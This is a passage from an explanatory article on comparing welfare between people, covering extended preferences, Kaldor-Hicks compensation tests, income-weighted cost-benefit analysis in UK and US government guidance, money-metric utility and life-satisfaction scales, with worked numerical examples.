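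People are likely to disagree about the weights. Suppose Ana would give health 80% and knowledge 20%, while Ben would give them 30% and 70%. If each uses their own weights, the problem of scale comes back. Counting a point of health as 1 for both of them makes Ana's gain 4 and Ben's loss 14. Counting a point of knowledge as 1 for both makes her gain 16 and his loss 6. Their views about health and knowledge are the same in both calculations.

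Respecting people's own weights also conflicts with the natural idea that anyone who has more of every good is better off. Adler and Decancq cite a proof of this by Marc Fleurbaey and Alain Trannoy, and Ana and Ben can illustrate it:

- Ana with 2 points of health and 7 of knowledge is better off than Ben with 1 and 6, because she has more of both.
- Ben is better off with 1 and 6 than with 7 and 2, because he prefers it.
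- Ben with 7 and 2 is better off than Ana with 6 and 1, because he has more of both.
- Ana is better off with 6 and 1 than with 2 and 7, because she prefers it.

Together, these statements imply that Ana with 2 and 7 is better off than herself. Adler and Decancq would give up the idea that more of everything is always better, because they think respect for people's autonomy requires deferring to their preferences. Someone who thinks knowledge is good even for people who don't care about it would give up deference to preferences instead.

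### Modest wants and expensive tastes

Suppose Dora and Edmund each live on £60 a week, and the town can give one of them another £20. Dora would need £80 a week to satisfy all her wants, while Edmund, who loves fine wine, would need £200. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the worst outcome for each is having no money, the best is having all their wants met, and satisfaction, as measured by their choices between lotteries, rises in a straight line with income between the two.

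Suppose also that the £20 would give each of them an extra hour of pleasure a day, at an intensity of 1 for Dora and 3 for Edmund. Dora would buy fresh vegetables and gain 3 points of health, and Edmund would buy wine and gain 5 points of aesthetic experience.

| What counts | Dora's gain | Edmund's gain | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 1 | 3 | Edmund |
| Preferences, by the zero-one rule | 0.25 | 0.10 | Dora |
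| Preferences, if £0 and £80 are equally good for both people | 0.25 | 0.25 | Neither |
| Objective goods, with 50% of the weight on health | 1.5 | 2.5 | Edmund |
| Objective goods, with 70% of the weight on health | 2.1 | 1.5 | Dora |

A hedonist gives the money to Edmund because Edmund would enjoy it more. Whether he cultivated his taste on purpose matters only if rewarding him would encourage others to acquire expensive tastes.

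Under the zero-one rule, the £20 raises Dora from 60/80 to 80/80 of full satisfaction and Edmund from 60/200 to 80/200. If Edmund reads about even better wines and now needs £400 for full satisfaction, his gain from the £20 falls from 0.10 to 0.05, though he enjoys the bottle he buys just as much. His satisfaction before the grant also falls, from 0.30 to 0.15. His more expensive taste therefore weakens his claim if the town maximizes total satisfaction and strengthens it if the town gives priority to whoever is least satisfied.

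Treating £80 as equally good for both removes the effect of Edmund's extra wants and produces a tie. If the town uses £200 as the upper point instead, the gains are 0.25 and 0.10 again, and Dora gets the money.

Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark explain in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008) that John Rawls judged people's situations by an index of "primary goods", which include rights, opportunities, self-respect, income and wealth. In his view, society owes people a fair share of these goods, and they are responsible for what they do with it. He would therefore not measure how satisfied Dora and Edmund are. They have the same income, so if they are equal in the other primary goods too, Edmund's taste for wine gives him no special claim.

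This seems right for wine, but suppose Edmund needs the £200 for medicine. His income is still the same as Dora's, so an index of primary goods gives him no special claim. Sen made this kind of objection to Rawls, using the example of a disabled person. The town could add health to the index, but it would have to decide how much weight to give health relative to income.

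## Judging lives by imagining oneself in another's place

People who wonder whether a neighbour's loss is worse than their own gain often imagine changing places with the neighbour. Some economists who wanted to base welfare on preferences alone hoped to make comparisons this way, using extended preferences, which rank combinations of a person and a situation. For example, an observer might compare being Ana with the park to being Ben with the library. If the observer can rank enough of these combinations, the result is a single ranking that covers both residents.

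### Whose tastes to imagine

Ana can imagine herself in Ben's place in two ways. She can picture living in his house, on his income and near a new pool, while keeping her own dislike of swimming. Or she can picture being Ben, with his love of swimming. Only the second is relevant to how well off Ben would be.

In 1966 the philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed the grading principle, a rule for judging which of two options is more just. An observer ranks the first option higher if she can pair each position under it with a position under the second, so that she would like every position under the first at least as much as its partner and would prefer at least one to its partner. The rule requires her to compare levels of welfare, but not the sizes of gains and losses.

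The principle goes wrong if observers keep their own tastes. Suppose Ana loves opera and Ben loves football. Under one plan, Ana gets a cheap opera ticket and Ben a cheap football ticket. Under another, Ana gets an expensive football ticket and Ben an expensive opera ticket. Both prefer an expensive seat to a cheap one at the same event, so each, judging by their own tastes, must rank the second plan higher. But each would rather have the ticket they get under the first.

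In 1970, Sen proposed a remedy, the "identity axiom", which requires anyone imagining themselves in Ben's position to rank Ben's alternatives as Ben does. Arrow called this way of judging other people's positions "extended sympathy".

### An equal chance of being anyone

John Harsanyi combined extended preferences with a gamble. The economist William Vickrey had sketched the idea in a paragraph in 1945, and Harsanyi first presented his version in 1953, in two pages without symbols. Economists now call Harsanyi's result the impartial observer theorem. It is separate from his aggregation theorem, which he introduced in 1955 (Mongin and Pivato 2018, *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*).

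Harsanyi thought that a moral judgement about society is the choice a person would make without knowing which member of society they were going to be. The argument has four steps:

1. Under each option *x*, an observer has a 1/*n* chance of being each of the *n* people affected, with that person's circumstances and tastes.
2. The observer's preferences between such gambles meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Some function *v*(*x*, *i*) therefore measures the observer's utility from being person *i* under option *x*, and the observer ranks options by the average, *V*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *v*(*x*, *i*).
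3. An observer who was certain to be person *i* would rank all options, and all lotteries between them, exactly as *i* does. Harsanyi called this the principle of acceptance. It means that *v*(*x*, *i*) can differ from *i*'s own utility function only in its zero and unit, so *v*(*x*, *i*) = *a*ᵢ·*u*ᵢ(*x*) + *b*ᵢ, with *a*ᵢ positive.
4. The constants *b*ᵢ are the same under every option, so the observer ranks the options by the weighted sum Σ *a*ᵢ·*u*ᵢ(*x*).

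The weights *a*ᵢ come from the observer's extended preferences. Suppose only Ana and Ben are affected, and an observer called Fay uses Ana's figures from the grant example as her scale. Fay is indifferent between being Ben with the park and a gamble with a 20% chance of being Ana with the park and an 80% chance of being Ana with the library. Being Ben with the park therefore scores 0.20 × 100 + 0.80 × 0 = 20. Being Ben with the pool scores 70, because Fay is indifferent between that and the same gamble with a 70% chance of being Ana with the park. Ben's own scale runs from 0 for the park to 100 for the pool, so each of his units is worth half of one of Ana's. The library is at 55 on his scale, so being Ben with the library scores 20 + 0.5 × 55 = 47.5.

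Another observer, Gil, thinks that being Ben with the park is exactly as good as being Ana with the library, and that being Ben with the pool is exactly as good as being Ana with the park. His figures for Ben are therefore 0, 100 and 55.

| | Park | Pool | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Ana, according to both observers | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Being Ben, according to Fay | 20 | 70 | 47.5 |
| Being Ben, according to Gil | 0 | 100 | 55 |
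| Fay's average | 60 | 40 | 23.75 |
| Gil's average | 50 | 55 | 27.5 |

Fay chooses the park and Gil chooses the pool. Both are impartial, give themselves an equal chance of being Ana or Ben, and accept Ana's and Ben's tastes completely. They disagree because Fay thinks the difference between Ben's best and worst projects is half as large as the difference between Ana's, while Gil thinks the two differences are equal. Harsanyi's argument therefore gives each observer a ranking, but gives society one only if all observers have the same extended preferences.

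### Harsanyi's appeal to psychological laws

Harsanyi thought that people seem to disagree about which lives they would rather have only because the lives have been described too briefly. He argued that if two people have different preferences, something in their genes or upbringing must have caused the difference, and that the laws of psychology would in principle tell us which causes lead to which preferences. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) gives the example of one person who would rather have an adventurous life and a taste for adventure, and another who would rather have a quiet life and a taste for quiet. Harsanyi thought they would agree once the description of each life also included whatever had caused the taste.

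Broome (1993) explains what is wrong with this argument in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*. Suppose psychologists do discover a formula that gives the utility of any life for a person shaped by any set of causes. The formula is the same for everyone, but it contains a different ranking of lives for each set of causes. It therefore gives Fay and Gil different rankings, because different causes shaped them, and it doesn't combine those rankings into one.

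Broome illustrates the point with someone whose preferences between comfort (*c*) and excitement (*e*) depend on age (*t*). These two formulas represent the same preferences at every age, because the second is just the first divided by *t*/100:

*U* = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*

*V* = log *c* + (100/*t* − 1) log *e*

For a life with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, using natural logarithms, *U* rises from 3.77 at age 20 to 3.89 at age 50, while *V* falls from 18.85 to 7.78. Neither change shows whether ageing helps or harms the person, because age only determines which preferences the person has. If a higher number did mean that the person was better off, ageing would be good for them according to *U* but bad according to *V*.

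Harsanyi's argument requires the same illegitimate comparison. It takes the number for Ana's life from the ranking of someone shaped as Ana was, and the number for Ben's life from the ranking of someone shaped as Ben was. We can rescale each ranking separately, so it means nothing that one number is larger than the other.

Broome offers himself as a counterexample to Harsanyi's conclusion. He would rather have an academic's life, including the character and pay, than a financial adviser's, because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He realizes he would value knowledge less if he were a financial adviser, but he values it highly now. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Both can include the causes of their values in the descriptions of the two lives, but those causes will still affect how they rank the descriptions.

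### Wanting a life and the welfare of the person living it

Broome finds another argument for agreement in the writings of Harsanyi and Arrow. If Fay became Ben in every respect, nothing of her own personality would be left. Being Ben would therefore be exactly as good for Fay, or for Gil, as it is for Ben. If Fay and Gil both prefer whatever would be better for them, they must have the same preferences about being Ana or Ben.

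Broome accepts this reasoning up to the assumption that people prefer whatever would be better for them, which could be true for either of two reasons. Welfare might consist in getting what one prefers, but then Fay's preference for being Ana would *make* Ana's life better than Ben's, and a stranger's preference can't do that. Or welfare might be something separate that people generally prefer to have more of, in which case Fay can be wrong about whose life is better, and her preference is at most evidence about it.

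Even rational and well-informed observers may disagree. Broome doubts that he or the financial adviser is making a mistake, since one of them cares more about knowledge and the other about luxury. He also doubts that there is always a fact about which of two lives is better.

People can also want to be someone for reasons that have little to do with how well that person's life goes. A music lover might prefer being a lonely, sick composer of great symphonies to being a contented clerk because she admires the symphonies. We could exclude this preference by counting only self-interested ones, but then we would have to separate what makes the composer's life admirable from what makes it good for him, which already requires some account of what welfare is.

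Broome's later paper, *Extended preferences* (1998), concludes that comparisons between people can't be based on preferences alone. He responds by rejecting the doctrine that all our information about welfare comes from preferences, not by inferring that comparisons are impossible.

### Sympathy instead of changing places

Another difficulty is that some facts that affect Ben's welfare may be ones that could not be true of Ana, in which case she can't coherently imagine living his life. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, Adler (2014) tries to avoid this problem by replacing self-interested imagination with sympathy. Ana asks what she would want for Ben, for his own sake. She can want him to have the pool without imagining that she is him, much as a parent can want a child to recover from an illness.

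Sympathy works well for comparing two lives that Ben might lead. But an observer who wants the best for both Ben and Ana cannot tell from that which of them is better off. To compare different people, Adler therefore relies on the observer's judgement about who has the better life.

Greaves and Lederman object that such a judgement is a belief, not a preference. Extended preferences were meant to explain, using only preferences, what makes it true that Ana is better off than Ben, and an observer's belief that she is better off doesn't explain this. The objection is strong against anyone who thinks welfare consists in satisfied preferences, but much weaker against a hedonist or an objective-list theorist, who can say what the observer's belief is about.

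Greaves and Lederman also think we can make sense of wanting to be someone else. They borrow a case from the philosopher David Lewis, in which a madman called Heimson believes that he is David Hume. Heimson may know that Heimson isn't Hume and still believe that *he himself* is Hume. If people can have beliefs of this kind, they can have preferences of this kind too. The object of such a preference is a complete possible world together with the person in it whose position the observer would occupy. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve had suggested imagining an observer with amnesia who hopes to learn that she is one person and not another, but Greaves and Lederman think the amnesia is unnecessary. A sick person can prefer being cured while knowing that no cure is coming, and Ana can likewise prefer being Ben while knowing that she is Ana.

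### Accepting other people's tastes

Harsanyi defended the principle of acceptance as a form of consumer sovereignty, the idea that a person's own preferences define their interests. But respecting people's choices doesn't require sharing their preferences, even in imagination, and two people can imagine the same life equally vividly but react to it differently. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Quinn thinks that Petra should choose her own dinner, and she chooses meat. He would still rather be Petra eating fish than Petra eating meat, even with all of Petra's tastes.

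Anyone who bases welfare on extended preferences still needs something like the principle of acceptance. Suppose Ana and Ben would each rather live in a quiet town than a busy one, but everyone would rather be Ana in the busy town than Ben in the quiet one, and Ben in the busy town than Ana in the quiet one. If we respect both people's preferences about their own lives and unanimous preferences, each of these lives is better than the next: Ana in the quiet town, Ana in the busy one, Ben in the quiet one, Ben in the busy one, and Ana in the quiet one again. Acceptance prevents this circle because it requires everyone to agree that Ben is better off in the quiet town, and Ana can't consistently agree to that if she has the other preferences.

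Greaves and Lederman consider whether rationality could require acceptance. If Ben's preferences about his own life determine what is better for him, a well-informed observer would know what is better for him, and it seems irrational to believe that one life is better than another without preferring it. They derive two versions of the theory from this argument and reject both.

In one version, rational observers must follow the facts about who is better off, but may prefer either life where there are no such facts. So if two rational observers have opposite preferences about a pair of lives, there is no fact about who is better off. In a country of millions, this would leave very few comparisons between people.

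In the other version, rational preferences match the facts about welfare exactly, so all rational observers agree. But the facts about welfare are supposed to come from what rational observers prefer, so the account is circular. Greaves and Lederman compare it to the theory that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, where being rational includes believing the truths of mathematics. Oddly, the account also implies that one person's ideal preferences can depend on whether some unrelated person exists, since the two people's preferences must agree. Greaves and Lederman conclude that extended preferences can't be the basis of comparisons.

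### Combining the observers' rankings

If observers disagree, someone who still wants to use extended preferences has to combine the observers' preferences. Adler suggested in 2012 that one life is at least as good as another if and only if every observer ranks it at least as high. Fay and Gil both rank being Ana with the park above being Ben with the library, so the rule ranks the first life higher. But Fay rates being Ben with the park above being Ana with the pool (20 to 10), while Gil rates it below (0 to 10), so the rule does not rank that pair.

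Greaves and Lederman (2016) argue in *Aggregating extended preferences* that this rule would make almost all lives incomparable in a real population. If even one rational person regarded education as a curse, we could not say that an educated life is better than an otherwise identical uneducated one.

An incomplete ranking may be acceptable. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models rough comparisons as an incomplete ranking of "psychophysical states", which describe a person's mind and body together. This suits cases like Nero and the other Romans, where we are sure of some comparisons and unsure of others. Under the unanimity rule, however, a single eccentric observer can block even the comparisons we are surest of.

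Other rules don't easily avoid this problem. Greaves and Lederman prove a theorem similar to Arrow's for any rule that respects unanimous strict preferences, ranks each pair of lives solely by how observers rank that pair, and treats observers even-handedly. Such a rule may give Ana's view extra weight when comparing lives that Ana might lead, provided it does the same for everyone else. If "better off than" is also transitive and observers' rankings can vary enough, every observer has a veto, meaning that if any observer strictly prefers one life to another, the rule can't rank the second strictly above the first. Unlike Arrow's theorem, this result doesn't assume that the rule ranks every pair.

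Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up the condition on pairs. The Borda count, for example, violates this condition. It gives each life points according to its position in each observer's ranking and adds up the points. But if positions in a ranking can be compared between people, we could compare Ana's and Ben's positions in their own ordinary rankings without asking anyone to imagine being someone else.

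They find the Kemeny–Young rule a more promising starting point. It considers every possible ranking of the lives, counts how often each ranking disagrees with an observer about a pair, and chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements. If 99 of 100 observers rank the educated life above the uneducated one, a ranking that agrees with them has one disagreement about that pair and a ranking that reverses the two has 99, so a lone dissenter no longer has a veto.

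The Kemeny–Young rule produces only a ranking of lives, whereas the town needs to compare the sizes of gains and losses. Greaves and Lederman suggest looking for a similar rule that combines the observers' utility functions into one, but they don't provide it. They note that, under plausible conditions, Harsanyi's aggregation theorem would require the combined function to be a weighted sum of the observers' functions. Someone would then have to choose the weights, which raises the same problem of scale for the observers that they were supposed to solve for Ana and Ben.

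Suppose one observer thinks that a unit on Ben's scale is worth 0.4 of a unit on Ana's, and another thinks it is worth 1.5. The average is 0.95, so the pool beats the park by 105 (10 + 95) to 100. But we could equally well express the same opinions in Ben's units. One of Ana's units is then worth 2.5 of Ben's according to the first observer and 0.67 according to the second. The average is now about 1.58, and the park beats the pool by 158 to 116.

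## Money as the common scale

Money looks like a better common scale than an observer's imagination, because people trade it for other things they want, and anyone can count it. Hicks, Kaldor and other new welfare economists hoped that measuring gains and losses in money would let them judge policies without comparing people's utilities.

### Could the winners compensate the losers?

The debate began with the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain that Britain repealed in 1846. Repeal made bread cheaper but harmed landowners. *Welfare Economics*, an encyclopedia article, recounts that Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that economists could call this a gain for the whole community only if they treated everyone affected as equal in some sense. Kaldor replied in 1939 that they didn't need this assumption and only had to show that the rest of the community could compensate the landowners in full and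 still be better off. He considered whether to pay the compensation a political question.

Hicks (1939) supported Kaldor later that year in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*. He compared judging an economy by everyone's preferences to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Nobody can combine the readings without weighting them, and equal weights are only one of many choices. He complained that Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou had added up gains in money without allowing for the different value of money to rich and poor.

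Kaldor's test seemed to avoid the choice of weights. Suppose bread buyers would pay up to £100 for repeal and landowners would need £60 to make up for it. The buyers could pay the £60 and keep gains worth £40. Everyone would then be at least as well off as before by their own preferences, and some would be better off. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement, or a potential Pareto improvement if the buyers could make the payment but don't.

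### When a change and its reversal both pass

Tibor Scitovsky found a flaw in the test in 1941. Suppose the town can divide some seaside land into garden plots and beach huts. Plan 1 gives Ana two plots and Ben one hut, while plan 2 gives Ana one plot and Ben two huts. Each would most like one plot and one hut. The scores below record only the order of their preferences.

| | Ana has | Ana's score | Ben has | Ben's score |
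|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 2 plots | 6 | 1 hut | 4 |
| Plan 2 | 1 plot | 4 | 2 huts | 6 |
| Plan 2, if Ben gives Ana a hut | 1 plot, 1 hut | 7 | 1 hut | 4 |
| Plan 1, if Ana gives Ben a plot | 1 plot | 4 | 1 plot, 1 hut | 7 |

Moving from plan 1 to plan 2 helps Ben and harms Ana. But Ben could give Ana a hut, which would leave her better off than under plan 1 and him no worse off, so the move passes the test. Once the town has adopted plan 2, going back helps Ana and harms Ben. But Ana could give Ben a plot, which would leave him better off than under plan 2 and her no worse off, so the move back also passes.

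Neither plan is wasteful. If Ana prefers a plot to a hut and Ben prefers a hut to a plot, no exchange within either plan would help one of them without harming the other. The contradiction arises because the test compares the actual outcome of one plan with every possible way of dividing the other plan's plots and huts.

Scitovsky proposed that a change should count as an improvement only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. This rule favours neither plan, but it still depends on who gets what. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains Paul Samuelson's objection, which the table illustrates. Scitovsky's rule ranks the third row above plan 1, but not plan 2, although plan 2 and the third row contain the same plots and huts. Samuelson thought one plan should count as better only if it could improve on *every* way of sharing out what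 the other provides. That avoids contradictions, but it leaves many pairs of policies unranked, including plans 1 and 2.

Economists disagree about how much the paradox matters in practice. *Scitovsky reversals and practical benefit-cost analysis* argues that reversals are unlikely in most applications. *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods*, an erratum by Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, corrects their earlier claim that a reversal requires an inferior good (one that people buy less of as they grow richer) when an economy's production possibilities stay the same. Even if reversals are rare, the losers usually receive nothing, which is a more common problem with the test.

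### Compensation that nobody pays

Interfluidity's *Welfare economics* gives the example of a country that opens to trade and ends up with more wine and more cloth in total. Its skilled cloth-makers lose their jobs and become grape-pickers, and they can now afford less of both. The winners could compensate them out of the extra wine and cloth. If they do, everyone gains and nobody needs to compare utilities. If they don't, the fact that they could have does nothing to make the cloth-makers less poor.

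Kaldor's test does not remove the need for comparisons. Friedman, in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics*, points out that unless the transfers take place, some people gain and others lose, so anyone who calls the result an improvement must weigh the gains against the losses. Kaldor could reply that he was measuring only the economy's capacity to satisfy wants and leaving the rest to politicians, but then passing the test is not by itself a reason to adopt a policy.

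Hicks offered a different defence in 1941. He thought that if a government adopts every policy that passes the test, people who lose from one will probably gain from others, and almost everyone will be better off in the long run. That is plausible when gains and losses fall more or less at random, but much less so if the same people keep losing, which a test based on money makes likely for the poor.

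### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

Applying the compensation test to a real policy requires valuing each gain and loss in money. A person's willingness to pay for something is the most they would pay to get or keep it. Their willingness to accept is the least they would take to go without it. The two amounts can differ because paying makes a person poorer and being paid makes them richer.

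Suppose that a person's utility from an income of *y* pounds is ln(*y*), and that losing a nearby meadow would lower their utility by 0.10. Someone with £10,000 a year would pay up to 10,000 × (1 − *e*^−0.10), or £952, to keep the meadow. They would need an extra 10,000 × (*e*^0.10 − 1), or £1,052, to be as well off without it.

This gap can decide the outcome. If a developer would make £1,000 by building on the meadow, the developer cannot afford the £1,052 that would compensate the resident, so building fails Kaldor's test. Hicks later proposed asking whether the losers could pay the winners to give up the change. The resident would pay only £952, too little to stop the developer, so building passes Hicks's test. Which amount we use depends on whether we think the resident already has a right to the meadow, and we can't learn that from preferences. For larger losses the gap can be enormous,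 because people can't pay more than they have but can demand any amount.

Income has a much larger effect. Someone with £100,000 and the same utility function would pay £9,516 to avoid the same loss of 0.10, ten times as much as the person with £10,000. If the town has to build an incinerator near one of them and chooses the site by adding up willingness to pay, it will build near the poorer person. It will do so even if the incinerator would lower the poorer person's utility by 0.50 and the richer person's by only 0.10, because the poorer person would still pay only £3,935 to avoid it.

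Economists who treat this total of pounds as a measure of welfare assume that a pound is worth the same to everyone. They therefore reintroduce the equal weights that Hicks had criticized in Marshall and Pigou.

The total is not even a reliable guide to whether the winners could compensate the losers. The New Palgrave Dictionary describes an example that Robin Boadway published in 1974, in which the total quantities of goods stay the same and only their distribution and relative prices change. The original distribution was efficient, so the winners can't fully compensate the losers out of the same goods. But when each person's gain or loss is valued at the new prices, the gains exceed the losses, and the same happens when the change is reversed. This problem disappears if relative prices don't change, as cost-benefit studies normally assume, but a total in pounds still gives the richer person's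 loss ten times the weight.

### Weighting pounds by income

The usual repair is to multiply each person's gains and losses by

(reference income ÷ own income)^η.

The exponent η (the Greek letter eta) says how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as income rises: when income goes up by 1%, the value of a further pound falls by about η%. If η is 0, every pound counts the same. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, as logarithmic utility implies. With a reference income of £30,000, the weights are:

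| Value of η | Weight at £15,000 | Weight at £60,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 1.25 | 2.38 | 0.42 | 5.7 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 6.1 |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | 0.38 | 7.0 |

A different reference income would multiply all the weights by the same number, so it would not change which project comes first.

In the grant example, suppose that a point on each resident's scale really is an equally large gain, and that Ana earns £20,000, Ben £40,000 and Cleo £30,000. With logarithmic utility, what people would pay for a small gain is proportional to their income, so suppose they would pay £2, £4 and £3 a point. Measured from each resident's least favourite project, their willingness to pay is:

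| | Park | Pool | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £200 | £20 | £0 |
| Ben | £0 | £400 | £220 |
| Cleo | £180 | £0 | £300 |
| Total, unweighted | £380 | £420 | £520 |
| Total, η = 1 | £480 | £330 | £465 |
| Total, η = 1.3 | £519 | £309 | £451 |

The library has the highest total in unweighted pounds, but the park has the highest total with either set of weights. The weights for η = 1 undo the effect of income, so they give exactly three times the original totals of 160, 110 and 155. The library would still come first for any η below about 0.91.

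This works only because we assumed that the residents' points were comparable. The formula gives everyone with the same income the same weight, so it can't show whether one of them has a greater capacity for satisfaction, which was Robbins's worry. Like Rawls's index of primary goods, it also leaves out differences in need, such as the cost of medicine.

### What governments use

British officials follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) when they assess spending proposals. To calculate a weight, they divide the national median income by the median income of the group affected and raise the result to the power 1.3. They first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children. They don't have to weight every proposal, but when they weight one, they must also show the unweighted figures.

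Governments also need η to compare generations. If people are richer in future, an extra pound will be worth less to them than it is to us, which is one reason to discount future benefits. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* used an η of 1 for this, while citing estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. The Treasury therefore assumed that the value of money falls more slowly with income between generations than between people alive today. Freeman and Groom's independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) recommended 1.25 for both comparisons and gave a plausible range of 1 to 1.5.

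The Treasury published its response to the Green Book discount rate review on 28 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026). The University of York (2026) reports that the government cut its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. The new rate does not imply any particular exponent for the income weights. Lowering the exponent from 1.3 to 1.25 would change the weights little. For example, the weight for a group on half the median income would fall from 2.46 to 2.38.

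In the United States, federal agencies follow Circular A-4 when they analyse the costs and benefits of regulations. A revision issued in November 2023 allowed them to use income weights and recommended an η of 1.4. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records that the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024. Trump's *Executive Order 14192*, signed on 31 January 2025, revoked it and reinstated the 2003 version, as the research group EDGI explains in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. Under the 2003 version, agencies should describe who gains and who loses, but separately from the main calculation and without weights.

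In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also withdrew the 2023 version of a companion circular on federal programmes and restored the 1992 version. The weights had not returned by February 2026, when Cordes (2026) published his peer review comments on the 2023 draft as *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* and noted that the final version was no longer in force.

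### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Many economists would rather choose projects by unweighted totals and help the poor through taxes and benefits. Suppose a project is worth £500 to someone with an income of £15,000 and costs £1,000 to someone with an income of £60,000. With the Treasury's exponent and a median income of £30,000, the weighted gain is £1,231 and the weighted loss is £406, so the project passes. But the government could tax the richer person £900 instead. Even if administration and weaker incentives to work used up a fifth of the money, the poorer person would get £720. Both would be better off than with the project.

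The project is the better way to help the poorer person only if taxes and benefits would waste more than half of the money. The project may also damage incentives as much as a tax does. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School argued in 1994 that legal rules favouring the poor discourage work in much the same way as taxes, since people lose the advantage as they earn more, and that such rules cause further inefficiency.

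The argument is sound if the tax transfer happens. But the official who assesses the project usually has no power over taxes, and the legislature may not intend to change them. If the official turns the project down and nobody raises the tax, the poorer person gets neither £500 nor £720. This is the problem of unpaid compensation again. The tax system also can't easily compensate some losers, such as people living next to a new incinerator, because tax offices record incomes and not exposure to smoke.

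The tax system does not remove the need for comparisons either, since a legislature that taxes one person to help another still has to judge whether the gain is worth the loss. The case for weights is therefore weaker when a better-targeted transfer is likely. The Green Book requires appraisals to show weighted and unweighted totals side by side, which at least lets ministers see when the case for a project depends on its weights and ask whether a transfer would work better.

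### Measuring welfare at fixed prices

Economists sometimes replace willingness to pay with money-metric utility. They choose a set of reference prices and ask how much income a person would need at those prices to be as well off as they are now. This amount is in pounds or dollars, and it rises whenever the person moves to a situation they prefer. Samuelson, who helped to develop the measure, warned against adding it across people.

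*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. Three households have incomes of $1, $1 and $2. They spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their incomes on good 1 and the rest on good 2, and each good costs $1. Reform A taxes good 1 and reform B taxes good 2. Each reform raises $1 in total if we ignore changes in what the households buy, as is usual for small reforms. The table gives each household's loss.

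| | Household 1 | Household 2 | Household 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reform A, in dollars | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Reform B, in dollars | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Reform A, in the common unit | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Reform B, in the common unit | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Reform A, money-metric | 0.10 | 0.29 | 1.16 | 1.55 |
| Reform B, money-metric | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.31 |

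The two reforms do equal harm when measured in dollars. Caradonna and Raines instead use a given percentage increase in everything a household consumes as the common unit, so they divide each household's loss by its income. Household 3 has twice the income of the others, so each dollar it loses counts half as much. Reform A does less harm in total (15/23, against 15/17 for reform B) because household 3 bears most of its cost.

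Caradonna and Raines calculate the money-metric figures at reference prices of $2 for good 1 and $1 for good 2. Household 3 spends most of its income on good 1, so at those prices it would need $3.33 to be as well off as it is now with $2. Each dollar it loses therefore counts as $1.67, compared with $1.11 for household 1. The richest household's losses now have the largest weight, and reform B comes out ahead.

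The reversal comes from the reference prices. If we use the actual prices instead, the money-metric totals tie at 1.00. If we swap the reference prices, so that good 1 costs $1 and good 2 costs $2, the total loss is 1.21 under reform A and 1.44 under reform B, so reform A ranks higher. The households' preferences, incomes and purchases are the same each time. Caradonna and Raines also show that no common unit could justify adding these money-metric figures.

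Their own total is equivalent to weighting dollars by income with η = 1. It treats a 1% cut in consumption as an equal loss for every household, though they do not claim that the cut feels equally bad to everyone. Anyone who prefers this total to a tie in plain dollars still needs a reason to count percentages equally instead of dollars.

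## Happiness ratings and health years

Researchers can ask people how well their lives are going instead of inferring their gains from what they would pay. The usual survey question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). Layard and Oparina (2026) report in *What is the public's social welfare function?* that almost 90% of OECD governments now ask a question like this. People may mean different things by the same number, so their answers may not be comparable even though they all use the same scale.

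### What a shared scale requires

Suppose satisfaction comes in amounts that we could compare between people if we could observe them. Ana rates an amount of 0 as 0 and an amount of 100 as 10, with equal steps in between. Ben's scale also starts at 0 and has equal steps, but he gives a 10 only to an amount of 140, because he can imagine a better life than she can. If both have an amount of 70, Ana answers 7 and Ben answers 5, so she looks better off. If both then gain 14, her answer rises by 1.4 and his by only 1.0, so her gain looks bigger.

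Cleo's scale is as wide as Ana's but starts higher, with 0 at an amount of 20 and 10 at 120. At an amount of 70 she answers 5, so she too looks worse off than Ana. But a gain of 14 raises her answer by 1.4, as much as it raises Ana's. Unit comparisons therefore do not need a shared zero if the two ends of the scale are equally far apart for everyone, whereas level comparisons need both ends to match. Unit comparisons also need every one-point step to be the same size. If moving from 2 to 3 is a bigger change than from 8 to 9, a one-point rise does not always mean the same gain, even for one person.

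Ranking countries by their average happiness ratings requires everyone to use a scale with the same zero, the same top and equal steps. *A Happy Probability* (2024) gives the example of the World Happiness Report, which put Finland first in 2023 with an average of 7.8. That ranking assumes that 10 out of 10 means the same to a Finn as to an American.

### Unequal steps

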